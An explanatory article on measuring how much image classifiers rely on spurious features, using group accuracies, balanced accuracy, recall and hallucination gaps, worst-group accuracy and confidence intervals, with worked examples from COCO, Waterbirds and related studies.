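# Measuring a classifier's reliance on spurious features with balanced accuracy and group gaps when no balanced test set exists

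## Why a classifier can score well while using the wrong feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tennis racket" or "no tennis racket". Developers train it by adjusting a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on many training pictures. They then measure its performance on a test set of labelled pictures that were not used in training. The usual score is standard accuracy, the share of correct predictions on the test set as collected.

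Test pictures mostly come from the same source as the training pictures. Photographs of tennis rackets, for example, usually include the players. A classifier trained on such photographs can get many answers right by detecting people, and this will also work on the test set because people hold the rackets there too.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained ResNet18, a small and widely used image network, to detect objects in COCO. COCO is a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of objects outlined. The network found the racket in 86.6% of pictures that contained both a racket and a person, but in only 41.2% of pictures that contained a racket and no person. It reported rackets that weren't there only in pictures with people.

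Rackets photographed without people may also be smaller or worse lit, so the difference between 86.6% and 41.2% does not by itself prove that the people cause it. To test this, the researchers took training pictures containing both rackets and people and covered the people with grey boxes, leaving the racket in view. The detector's answer changed in 63% of these pictures.

### The target, the spurious feature and the four groups

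The target is the object or class that a classifier should detect, here the racket. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the target in the data but does not make a picture an instance of it, here the person. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with controlled correlations, reserves the word "spurious" for correlated features that the classifier actually uses to predict the class. In the broader usage, a person is a spurious feature for rackets whether or not a detector relies on people.

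Each picture belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it contains the target and whether it contains the spurious feature. Plumb and colleagues call the target "Main", which explains the group names.

| Group | Racket | Person | Share of COCO pictures | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 3.0% | 86.6% |
| Just Main | yes | no | 0.03% | 41.2% |
| Just Spurious | no | yes | 51% | 99.5% |
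| Neither | no | no | 46% | about 100% |

The accuracies come from Plumb and colleagues. The shares follow from three rounded frequencies they report: 3% of COCO pictures contain a racket, 54% contain a person, and 99% of the racket pictures contain a person.

The scheme also applies to targets that are not objects. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a classifier to tell runways from streets, with airplanes as the spurious feature. At one decision threshold, it recognised 89.3% of runways with a plane in the picture and 50.7% of those without one. Planes hurt its accuracy on streets, which was 74.2% with a plane in the picture and 100% without one.

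Using context is sometimes acceptable. *Spawrious* notes that people do it too, and counts a spurious feature as harmful when it can trigger the prediction without the object. Plumb and colleagues add that removing the reliance may not be worth the effort if one is certain that the mix of pictures won't change. For example, a racket detector used only on broadcast tennis could keep relying on the players, but it would be a poor choice for sorting photographs of second-hand sports equipment.

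### Why standard accuracy conceals the difference

Standard accuracy weights each group by its frequency. Multiplying the shares in the table by the accuracies and adding up gives about 99.3% for the racket detector. Suppose someone repaired it completely, so that it found rackets without people as often as rackets with them. Just Main makes up three pictures in ten thousand, so standard accuracy would rise by about 0.014 of a percentage point. No one would notice. (A program that answered "no racket" to every picture would score 97%.)

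Leaving out all the pictures without rackets helps less than one might expect. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, derive a short identity that shows why. Write α for the share of target pictures that lack the spurious feature. Then:

accuracy on Both − accuracy on all target pictures = α × (accuracy on Both − accuracy on Just Main)

For rackets, α is 0.01 and the bracket is 45.4 points, so the detector's accuracy on all racket pictures is less than half a point below its accuracy on rackets with people. Class-balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, has the same problem, because pictures with people still outnumber the others in the racket class by about a hundred to one. As the correlation in the data gets stronger, a classifier gains more from using the shortcut, but α also gets smaller. A gap of any given size then lowers the average less, so an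 ordinary test is less able to reveal the shortcut.

On the pictures without rackets, high accuracy on a large group can also mislead, because even a low error rate can add up to many errors. The detector was 99.5% accurate on Just Spurious, but that group holds about half of COCO, and Plumb and colleagues found that roughly 40% of all the detector's errors came from it.

Developers also use standard accuracy to choose between versions of a model, which can lead them to pick a worse one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives an example.

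The study (2026) tuned its classifiers by their accuracy on held-out pictures, but they did consistently poorly on the minority groups, where the shortcut doesn't help. On the training pictures, they often reached perfect accuracy for those groups because they had memorised the few examples. Group accuracies therefore have to be measured on pictures outside the training set.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that, in bad cases, a model can be accurate on average but do no better than guessing where the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) examined two classifiers that both recognised glasses with strong accuracy, and found that they relied on different features and had quite distinct spurious patterns. According to that paper, it makes less sense to blame a shortcut for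 a weak classifier's mistakes, because these often come from poor training or from confusion between similar classes.

Newer and much larger models show the same weakness. Hosseini and colleagues tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about a picture in text, by asking whether a given object was present. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest spurious feature was present and 67.6% when it was absent. For Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. For tennis rackets, the strongest feature was the court in all five models tested, and recognition was 12.0 to 19.3 points lower without it. These figures are for the worst feature for each object, not a typical one, because the researchers tested a list of candidates and kept the one with the largest gap.

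### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

Two experiments by Plumb and colleagues are evidence that a model's reliance on a spurious feature can't be inferred just by counting how often people appear with rackets in the training data. They ran the experiments as part of their work on SPIRE, a method for finding and reducing such reliance.

The controlled experiment used 13 pairs of COCO objects, with a series of 2,000-picture training sets for each pair. In every set, the target appeared in half the pictures and so did the second object, but the number of pictures containing both varied. At the strongest positive correlation, 97.5% of the pictures with the second object also contained the target, so 975 pictures had both objects, 975 had neither, 25 had only the target and 25 had only the second object. The researchers then measured accuracy on a mix of pictures in which the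 second object did not help predict the target. For 8 of the pairs, accuracy fell as the correlation grew stronger in either direction. For the other 5, accuracy fell little or not at all even as the positive correlation became nearly perfect, so those models mostly did not rely on the second object even though it was a useful predictor in training.

In the full-data experiment, the detector's answer about one object sometimes depended on a second object that was uncorrelated with it. The researchers trained a single detector on all the COCO objects. For each of about 2,700 pairs, they covered the second object and counted how often the detector's answer about the target changed. In 29 pairs, it changed at least 40% of the time. Some of these pairs, such as racket and person, were strongly correlated. Toothbrush and person were uncorrelated, since 54% of toothbrush pictures contain a person,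 the same share as in COCO overall. Bird and sheep were also uncorrelated.

The grey boxes alone are unlikely to account for rates above 40%. Covering part of a picture makes it unusual, which could change any detector's answer, but across all pairs the answer changed only 10.0% of the time on average, with a median of 7.7%. The researchers also checked the 29 pairs on unedited pictures and found large accuracy gaps. They conclude that a strong correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to learn a spurious pattern.

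Theory and other experiments suggest that a classifier's use of a feature may depend on how easy the feature is to learn as well as how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a network learns a shortcut more readily as the shortcut's correlation with the true label rises. But the same paper examined two shortcuts in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and the network learned one of them faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

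That may also reconcile the 5 resistant pairs with a theorem in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which proves that in a small network the spurious feature inevitably dominates when the correlation is at its maximum. In that setting, the true label depends on a combination of two inputs, neither useful alone, while the shortcut is a simple linear signal. This makes the shortcut much easier to learn, but one of two ordinary objects in a photograph need not have such an advantage over the other. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) explains some failures to which the standard notions of spurious correlation do not apply.

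So the model itself has to be tested, and looking at where it "attends" is a weak test. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a detector missed the racket in a tennis photograph when the player was covered, and still detected a racket when the racket was removed and the player left in place. Yet a user might have concluded that the player was irrelevant from the photograph's saliency map, which highlights the regions with the most influence on a prediction, because it highlighted the racket and the court.

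### The pictures one needs are the rare ones

The most direct test compares accuracies between groups. It needs pictures from all four, but the correlation makes some groups rare. Just Main, the group that reveals the racket detector's reliance on the wrong feature, has only 34 pictures in all of COCO. Even if a test set included all of them, one changed answer would move the group's accuracy by about three points. Plumb and colleagues had to add pictures from Google Images to the groups that were too small, so that each had at least 30.

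Small groups are not limited to rackets. The 80 kinds of object in COCO form 3,160 pairs, and only the 13 pairs in the controlled experiment had at least 100 test pictures in every group. A group can also be empty. Some photographs of skin lesions show coloured stickers on the skin. If a collection has stickers only beside harmless lesions, it contains no pictures of malignant lesions with stickers, so accuracy for that group can't be measured from the existing pictures.

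Edited images seem to solve the shortage of pictures in Just Main. An edited image, or counterfactual image, is a real picture altered to move it from one group to another. For example, covering or painting out the player in a tennis photograph while leaving the racket turns a picture from Both into one for Just Main. COCO has about a hundred pictures in Both for each one in Just Main, so there are plenty to edit. The comparison is also cleaner in one respect, because a picture and its edited version differ only in what the edit changed, whereas natural pictures of rackets with and without people differ in many other ways.

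However, editing a person out of an image also leaves a grey box or a smudged patch of background, and a classifier can respond to that too. Plumb and colleagues used edited images to find spurious patterns and retrain their models, but they computed group accuracies only on natural images, because a model trained on edited images might otherwise score well by using the marks of the editing.

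## Computing balanced accuracy and the group gaps

All the metrics that measure reliance on a spurious feature use a classifier's accuracies on the same four groups: Both, Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither. Some metrics average these accuracies with different weights, and others subtract one from another.

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 pictures, half of which contain the target. The spurious feature appears in 90% of the pictures with the target and 10% of those without it.

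| Group | Pictures | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Just Main | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Just Spurious | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Neither | 450 | 441 | 98% |

The classifier gets 947 of the 1,000 pictures right, so its standard accuracy is 94.7%. It gets only 65 right among the 100 pictures where the feature points to the wrong answer, but those pictures are only a tenth of the test set.

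### The balanced distribution

Plumb and colleagues evaluate classifiers on what they call the balanced distribution. In it, the target is as common as in the original data, but the spurious feature appears in half of the pictures with the target and half of the pictures without it. The feature's presence is then independent of the target's, so relying on the feature neither helps nor harms in itself. They chose not to reverse the correlation, because that would directly penalize a model for using the feature.

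The target's frequency stays the same because it determines how much missed targets count relative to false alarms, and changing it would alter the score for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature.

On the balanced distribution, Both and Just Main each have a share of P(target)/2, where P(target) is the target's frequency. Just Spurious and Neither each have a share of (1 − P(target))/2. Multiplying each group's accuracy by its share and adding up gives:

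balanced accuracy = P(target) × mean(accuracy on Both, accuracy on Just Main) + (1 − P(target)) × mean(accuracy on Just Spurious, accuracy on Neither)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 84% = 81.5%, which is 13.2 points below the standard accuracy.

This calculation requires only an accuracy for each group, not a balanced test set. The same method estimates accuracy for any other mix of groups. If someone expected the feature in 70% of pictures with the target and 30% of the others, the estimated accuracy would be 88.1%.

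Such estimates assume that only the mix of groups changes and that the pictures within each group stay similar. If the rackets pictured without people were also smaller or darker in a new collection, accuracy on Just Main would change, and reweighting the old accuracies would not predict the result. Reweighting also gives a small group more influence, so the sampling error in its accuracy has a larger effect on the score. Here, the 50 pictures in Just Main determine a quarter of the score.

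### Why the feature gets a 50% chance

One could also remove the correlation by giving the spurious feature its natural frequency both with and without the target. Plumb and colleagues considered and rejected this, using forks and dining tables as their example. Dining tables appear in 10% of COCO pictures but in 76% of those with forks, so there are about three fork pictures with a table for each one without. At the natural frequency, only 10% of fork pictures would have a table, making the ratio one to nine.

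Suppose a detector found 90% of the forks in pictures with tables and 50% of the others. It would find about 80% of forks on the original mix, 70% with the 50% rule, and 54% at the natural frequency. Pictures with tables outweigh the others three to one in the original mix, but at the natural frequency the others outweigh them nine to one. Equal weights never make the less common group the more important one, and the researchers regard 50% as the more conservative choice unless domain knowledge justifies the large shift to the natural frequency.

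The choice makes little difference for common features. People appear in 54% of COCO pictures, so the racket detector would find 65.7% of rackets at the natural frequency and 63.9% under the 50% rule.

The 50% rule is a convention and doesn't predict the mix of pictures a classifier will encounter in its intended use. Someone who knows that mix can weight the same group accuracies by it and report the result alongside balanced accuracy.

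### The recall gap and the hallucination gap

Balanced accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed targets and false alarms. Two differences between group accuracies separate them:

recall gap = accuracy on Both − accuracy on Just Main

hallucination gap = accuracy on Neither − accuracy on Just Spurious

Recall is the share of pictures containing the target in which the classifier finds it. The recall gap measures how much more often the classifier finds the target when the spurious feature is also present. In the example, the gap is 98 − 60 = 38 percentage points.

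A hallucination, or false alarm, is a report of a target that isn't in the picture. The hallucination gap is the false-alarm rate with the spurious feature minus the false-alarm rate without it. In the example, the classifier raises false alarms in 30% of the Just Spurious pictures and 2% of the Neither pictures, so the gap is 28 percentage points.

Neither gap depends on how common the target is or how large the groups are, so each can be used to calculate how accuracy would change if the feature became more or less common within a class. If the feature's frequency in pictures with the target fell from 90% to 50%, accuracy on those pictures would fall by 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 points. If its frequency in the other pictures rose from 10% to 50%, accuracy on those would fall by 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 points. Each class makes up half the test set, so overall accuracy would fall by the mean of the two, 13.2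 points, which is the difference between standard and balanced accuracy. If both gaps were zero, standard and balanced accuracy would be equal no matter how strongly the feature and target were correlated in the test set.

The gaps don't show how good a classifier is. One that got 60% of the pictures right in every group would have no gaps, and a gap can close because accuracy fell in the better group.

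### Worst-group accuracy and average group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, which is 60% in the example. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the gold standard in earlier research on this kind of problem, and *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) still calls it the standard evaluation benchmark.

Worst-group accuracy is popular because it is the lowest accuracy that any change in the mix of groups could produce, again assuming that the pictures inside each group stay similar. Accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the same argument to train networks by minimising the loss on the worst group to protect against every possible mix.

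But worst-group accuracy describes only one of the four groups. If accuracy on Just Spurious rose from 70% to 98%, the hallucination gap would disappear, but worst-group accuracy would still be 60%. Worst-group accuracy can also be low for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature. For example, a target that is hard to see might have 60% accuracy on Both and on Just Main, with no recall gap.

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other metrics, including worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct.

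Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies. It equals balanced accuracy when half of the pictures contain the target, so it is also 81.5% in the example. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main score.

One of their datasets shows how much balanced accuracy can differ from standard accuracy. The task is to tell growing follicles from primordial ones in microscope images of rat ovaries. Follicles are the structures in which egg cells develop, and the layers of cells around the egg determine the correct label. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size is a spurious feature. Of the 1,507 images, 459 show large growing follicles and 776 show small primordial ones. Another 117 show small growing follicles, and 155 show large primordial ones.

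A program that judged only by size would classify 1,235 images correctly, for a standard accuracy of 82%. It would be right on every image in two groups and wrong on every image in the other two, so its average group accuracy would be 50%. The classifier that Bender and colleagues started with scored 65.9% before any correction.

An average group accuracy of 50% could come from complete reliance on the spurious feature or from guessing. The individual group accuracies distinguish the two. Guessing gives about 50% in every group, while complete reliance gives 100% in two groups and 0% in the others.

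### What "average accuracy" means on Waterbirds

Papers that use Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, usually report worst-group accuracy alongside an average accuracy. The average in Sagawa and colleagues' paper is not the share of test images classified correctly.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because with the training proportions the rare groups would have had too few pictures for accurate estimates. The researchers could choose the proportions because they made the pictures themselves. They couldn't do the same for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which they used hair colour as the label and blond men were rare.

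Plain accuracy on the Waterbirds test set is therefore already a balanced accuracy. To report performance on the original mix of groups, Sagawa and colleagues calculate accuracy for each group in the test set and weight it by that group's share of the training set. The largest group has a weight of 73.0% and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has a weight of 1.2%.

With this weighting, a normally trained network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate lowered the average by only about half a percentage point.

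Reweighting results from a balanced test set to match a skewed mix of groups uses the same arithmetic as balanced accuracy, but in the opposite direction. Two papers can therefore report quite different averages for the same network if only one reweights.

### Class-balanced accuracy

The name "balanced accuracy" also has two meanings. In much of machine learning, it means the average of the per-class accuracies, a usage commonly traced to *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (Brodersen et al., 2010). "Class-balanced accuracy" is a clearer name for that metric. Yang and colleagues report it separately from accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which they call "adjusted accuracy".

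Class-balanced accuracy corrects for the unequal frequency of the classes. A program that answered "no racket" to every COCO picture would have a standard accuracy of 97% but a class-balanced accuracy of 50%. But the metric does not change the mix of groups inside each class. In the running example, the classifier correctly labels 471 of the 500 pictures with the target (94.2%) and 476 of the 500 without it (95.2%). The mean is 94.7%, the same as standard accuracy, even though accuracy is low on some groups.

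The table compares the metrics for the running example and the racket detector. The detector's values follow from the group accuracies and frequencies that Plumb and colleagues report.

| Metric | Running example | Racket detector |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.5% | 98.7% |
| Average group accuracy | 81.5% | 81.8% |
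| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 41.2% |
| Recall gap | 38 points | 45.4 points |
| Hallucination gap | 28 points | 0.5 points |

### When the target is rare

The racket detector has a larger recall gap than the classifier in the running example, but its balanced accuracy is 98.7%. Rackets appear in only 3% of pictures, and the balanced distribution keeps that frequency, so missed rackets hardly affect the score. The program that always predicts "no racket" would score 97% on the balanced distribution too.

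The hallucination gap has the opposite problem of looking too small. It is only half a point, but Just Spurious is such a large group that it accounts for roughly 40% of the detector's errors. In 10,000 COCO pictures, the detector would raise about 25 false alarms and miss about 42 rackets. Plumb and colleagues therefore measure changes in a gap relative to its original size, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 points counts as a 50% reduction.

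When the classes are about equally common, the researchers use balanced accuracy and the two gaps at the standard decision threshold. For rare targets, they use average precision and versions of the gaps that cover many thresholds.

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1 and predicts "yes" when the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold raises recall because the classifier finds more targets, but it tends to reduce precision because false alarms usually increase too. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Pictures without a racket that the detector correctly rejects don't affect precision, so including many easy ones can't inflate average precision.

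On the balanced distribution, one can calculate the points on this curve from the four groups. At each threshold:

recall = mean(accuracy on Both, accuracy on Just Main)

false-alarm rate = mean(false-alarm rate on Just Spurious, false-alarm rate on Neither)

precision = P(target) × recall / (P(target) × recall + (1 − P(target)) × false-alarm rate)

The racket detector's accuracies in the first table of group results give a recall of 63.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Precision is then about 89%, so roughly one in nine reported rackets would not be there. Plumb and colleagues report that average precision for rackets, taken over all thresholds, falls 14 points, from 93.9 (out of 100) on the original distribution to 79.9 on the balanced one. Accuracy falls by less than one point.

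Average precision depends on how common the target is. A detector that ranked pictures at random would score about the target's frequency, which is around 3 for rackets. Because the balanced distribution preserves that frequency, the difference between 93.9 and 79.9 does not come from a change in how common rackets are.

### Runways and streets

The runway experiment shows a much larger fall. Plumb and colleagues selected COCO pictures whose captions contained "runway" or "street" but not both. This gave 1,134 training pictures of runways and 12,543 of streets.

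| Classifier | Average precision, original data | Average precision, balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 95.0 | 48.9 |
| Retrained with SPIRE | 92.8 | 83.2 |
| Retrained with Feature Splitting | 93.7 | 47.8 |

The group accuracies at the single threshold reported earlier help explain the drop from 95.0 to 48.9. On the balanced distribution, they give a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 12.9%, because the classifier mistook about a quarter of streets with planes for runways. If runways made up about 8% of the balanced distribution, as they do in the training data, only about a third of the pictures labelled "runway" would show one. In the original data, streets with planes are too rare for these errors to matter much.

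To retrain the classifier with SPIRE, the researchers removed the planes from every training picture that had them and added planes to every picture that did not. This lowered average precision by 2.2 points on the original data and raised it by 34.3 points on the balanced distribution. An earlier method, Feature Splitting, did not help here. It treats some of a network's features as useful for recognising objects in their usual context and others as useful for recognising them out of context.

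On the original data alone, the normally trained classifier ranks first of the three and SPIRE ranks last. The results are averages over sixteen trials, and SPIRE's gain on the balanced distribution is much larger than its standard deviation of 7.3 points.

### Gaps averaged over thresholds

A recall gap at one threshold partly reflects the choice of threshold. Both gaps are zero if the threshold is so low that the classifier labels every example positive, or so high that it labels every example negative, because recall is then 1 or 0 in every group. Two classifiers that rely equally on the spurious feature can therefore show different gaps at a threshold of 0.5 just because one gives higher scores overall.

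To avoid depending on a single threshold, Plumb and colleagues calculate the absolute recall gap at every threshold and plot it against recall on the balanced distribution. The area under this curve is the average recall gap. They calculate the average hallucination gap the same way, also against recall. In the runway experiment, SPIRE reduced the average recall gap by 82.1% and the average hallucination gap by 75.5%.

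### Signed and unsigned gaps

These averages use absolute values, so a gap of −20 points counts the same as a gap of 20 points. They therefore don't show the direction of reliance, which matters because a classifier can use a spurious feature as evidence either for or against the target.

For example, cats appear in about 4% of COCO pictures but in only about 1% of those with ties, and Plumb and colleagues identified the pair as one on which their detector relied. A detector that treats a cat as a sign that there is no tie will miss more ties and raise fewer false alarms about ties when a cat is present, so its recall gap and hallucination gap are both negative. Among the pairs they identified, the gaps were generally positive where the two objects were positively correlated and negative where they were negatively correlated. For an uncorrelated pair such as toothbrush and person, the direction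 can't be predicted from the data and has to be read from the sign of the measured gap.

Deng and colleagues make a similar point about a measure of a network's internal features. They remove the component associated with an attribute, such as a background, and measure how much accuracy changes for the group related to the attribute and for the unrelated group. The absolute difference between the two changes shows that the removal affects the groups differently, but not whether the component was helping or interfering. The signed change for each group gives some indication of this, but they caution that it is not proof, because the removed component may also contain information about the class.

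Absolute values are useful when averaging over many pairs of objects, since gaps of +20 and −20 points would otherwise cancel out and suggest no reliance. But they can hide an overcorrection. If retraining changes a recall gap from +10 to −10 points, the unsigned gap stays at 10, even though the classifier now does better without the feature than with it. Taking absolute values also biases the estimated gap upwards. If the true gap is zero, for example, random error can only make the unsigned gap larger. The signed gaps at a stated threshold are therefore worth reporting alongside the unsigned averages.

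The signs of the two gaps are also informative together. Both gaps are positive when a classifier treats the feature as evidence for the target, because it finds more real targets when the feature is present but also raises more false alarms. If the recall gap is positive and the hallucination gap is negative, the classifier is more accurate on both classes when the feature is present. This may be because pictures with people are sharper or better lit, and therefore easier to classify whether or not they contain a racket.

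## Estimating the metrics from natural images when groups are small

The first procedure to try is to label every test image for the target and the spurious feature, compute the accuracy in each of the four groups, and use these accuracies to calculate balanced accuracy and the two gaps. The groups can differ greatly in size, as long as each has enough images for a usable estimate.

Reweighting can't help when a group is empty, though. If the running example had no Just Main pictures, its balanced accuracy would be (98 + a + 70 + 98) / 4, where a is the unknown percentage accuracy on Just Main. Balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 91.5%, and the recall gap anywhere from −2 to 98 points. Having a single picture would hardly help, because the measured accuracy on the group could only be 0% or 100%.

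Labelling errors also distort the metrics most in small groups. For rackets in COCO, Both is about a hundred times as large as Just Main, so if annotators missed the person in 1% of the Both pictures, about half of the pictures labelled Just Main would be mislabelled. The racket detector's measured accuracy on that group would rise from 41.2% to about 64%, and its recall gap would shrink by half. Such omissions do occur in COCO, and Hosseini and colleagues left keyboards, dining tables and sports balls out of their false-alarm tests because these objects often appear in pictures without an annotation. Checking every picture in a small group by eye takes little time.

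### How precise the estimates are

The classifier in the running example got 30 of the 50 Just Main pictures right. Another 50 pictures of the same kind might have given 26 or 34. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and a good choice for an accuracy is the Wilson interval. With p for the measured accuracy, n for the number of pictures and z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

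For 30 correct answers out of 50, the interval is about 46% to 72%. It contains every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 60%, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same interval here but fails when a classifier gets everything right. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

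For the gaps and balanced accuracy, one can combine the standard errors of the groups. Write s for √(p(1 − p)/n). In the running example, s is 0.7 points for Both and for Neither, 6.9 for Just Main and 6.5 for Just Spurious. Then:

margin of the recall gap = 1.96 × √(s² of Both + s² of Just Main)

margin of balanced accuracy = 1.96 × √(sum over the groups of weight² × s²)

The recall gap is therefore 38 ± 14 points and the hallucination gap 28 ± 13 points. Balanced accuracy is 81.5% ± 5 points. Its uncertainty is smaller because each group has a weight of only a quarter and the estimation errors of different groups partly cancel.

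Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the two small groups. Adding any number of Both pictures would narrow the recall gap's margin of error by less than a tenth of a point, but having 200 Just Main pictures instead of 50 would halve it to about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 395 Just Main pictures.

Thirty pictures per group, the minimum that Plumb and colleagues used, can be enough to show a large gap. An accuracy of about 41% on 30 pictures has a Wilson interval of roughly 26% to 59%, well below the racket detector's 86.6% on Both. A gap of 5 or 10 points would be much harder to distinguish from chance with so few pictures.

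If the target is rare, balanced accuracy can look precise even when the recall gap is not. The Just Main group has a weight of only 1.5% in the racket detector's balanced accuracy, so an 18-point margin of error for that group adds about a quarter of a point to the margin of error for balanced accuracy.

All these formulas treat the pictures as independent. Ten photographs from the same tennis match provide less information than ten from different matches, so the true margin for such photographs is wider than the one calculated. The formulas also describe only one trained network. Retraining it from a different random start can change the group accuracies, so Plumb and colleagues averaged their main results over eight or sixteen training runs.

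### Why the largest gap comes out too large

Some evaluations summarise the groups by subtracting the lowest accuracy from the highest. On average, this overestimates the true gap. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in all four groups, and each group has 50 test pictures. The measured accuracies will vary around 90% by chance, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The expected difference between the highest and lowest of four such estimates is about 2.06 standard errors, or almost 9 points, although the true gap is zero. Even with 1,000 pictures per group, it would be about 2 points.

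Worst-group accuracy is also biased, but downward. In this example its estimate would average about 86%, four points below the true value. The signed recall gap is unbiased because its definition fixes in advance which accuracy to subtract from which, so chance errors in the two directions cancel on average.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising how much a model's performance differs between groups. Their groups are mostly demographic, but the mathematics is the same. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six summaries overestimated the true differences. For one of them, the variance of the group accuracies, they could calculate the size of the error:

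expected variance of the measured accuracies = variance of the true accuracies + average of s² over the groups

The correction subtracts an estimate of the last term. In the running example, this lowers the standard deviation between groups (the square root of the variance) from 19.5 to 18.9 points, so little of the measured difference is noise. In the example with four equally accurate groups, all of the measured difference is noise, and the corrected variance averages zero. The correction works only for the variance. Lum and colleagues have no such formula for the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy.

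### Why an ordinary bootstrap can fail

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval for any metric. A program draws pictures at random from each group, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size. It recomputes the metric on that sample, repeats both steps many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The measured group accuracies already differ from the true ones by chance, and bootstrap resampling scatters them again around the measured values, so chance variation enters the differences between groups twice. For a group of n pictures with true accuracy μ, Lum and colleagues derive the variance of a resampled accuracy as 2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n², almost double the variance of the original measurement. With four equally accurate groups of 50 pictures, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy would average about 12 points across bootstrap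 samples, compared with 9 in the original data. A bootstrap interval for this gap would almost never include the true value of zero.

Their remedy, a "double-corrected" estimator, subtracts the larger variance from each bootstrap result. They tested it on simulations with 100 groups averaging about 50 people each. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance between groups.

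| True accuracies of the groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |
| Spread from 10% to 90% | 10–15% | 60–68% | 93–95% |

The choice of interval can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. With uncorrected intervals, its rate of recognising high earners clearly seemed to differ by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

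An ordinary bootstrap is adequate for the signed recall gap, unless a group has no errors or no correct answers. If the classifier got all 30 pictures in a group right, every resample of that group would score 100%, and the bootstrap would not reflect the uncertainty that the Wilson interval shows.

### Testing the gaps with the meval toolbox

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a Python toolbox that automates many of these calculations for medical images. It needs a table of predictions, correct labels and image properties, but not the model. It computes Wilson intervals for accuracy and similar ratios, and offers a bootstrap for other metrics. Users can set a minimum group size.

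The toolbox uses a permutation test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. For the recall gap, such a test would shuffle the "person" and "no person" labels among the racket pictures many times and count how often the shuffled data produced a gap at least as extreme as the real one. The toolbox divides each difference by its estimated standard error before comparing them.

By default, the toolbox compares each group with a complementary group that differs in every attribute. With both racket and person as attributes, it compares Just Main with Just Spurious, which does not give the recall gap. Using person as the only attribute solves this. The difference in sensitivity (recall) is then the recall gap, and the difference in specificity (accuracy on pictures without the target) has the same magnitude as the hallucination gap.

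The toolbox also applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Without it, testing 2,700 pairs of COCO objects at the 5% level would flag about 135 pairs by chance even if the detector relied on none of them.

In a test on 1,757 chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found that specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups at a single decision threshold, but the area under the ROC curve did not. The area measures how well a classifier ranks positive pictures above negative ones, regardless of the threshold. It is a poor substitute for the recall and hallucination gaps. If the presence of a person raised every picture's racket score by the same amount, the rankings within the group with people and the group without them would not change. The area would therefore stay the same in both groups, even though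 the classifier was using people as evidence for rackets.

### Finding more natural pictures

If the margins are too wide, the most direct solution is to collect more pictures for the small groups, as Plumb and colleagues did with Google Images. A web search can quickly find pictures of rackets without people, but it may return product photographs in which the racket is large, sharp and on a white background. The recall gap will look too small if the extra pictures are easier than COCO's, and too large if they are harder.

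To check whether the change of source affects the results, someone who searches for rackets without people can also download rackets with people from the same source. If the detector finds about 87% of those rackets, as it does in COCO's Both group, the change of source probably has little effect. If it doesn't, it is safer to take both groups from the web and compute the gap on those images.

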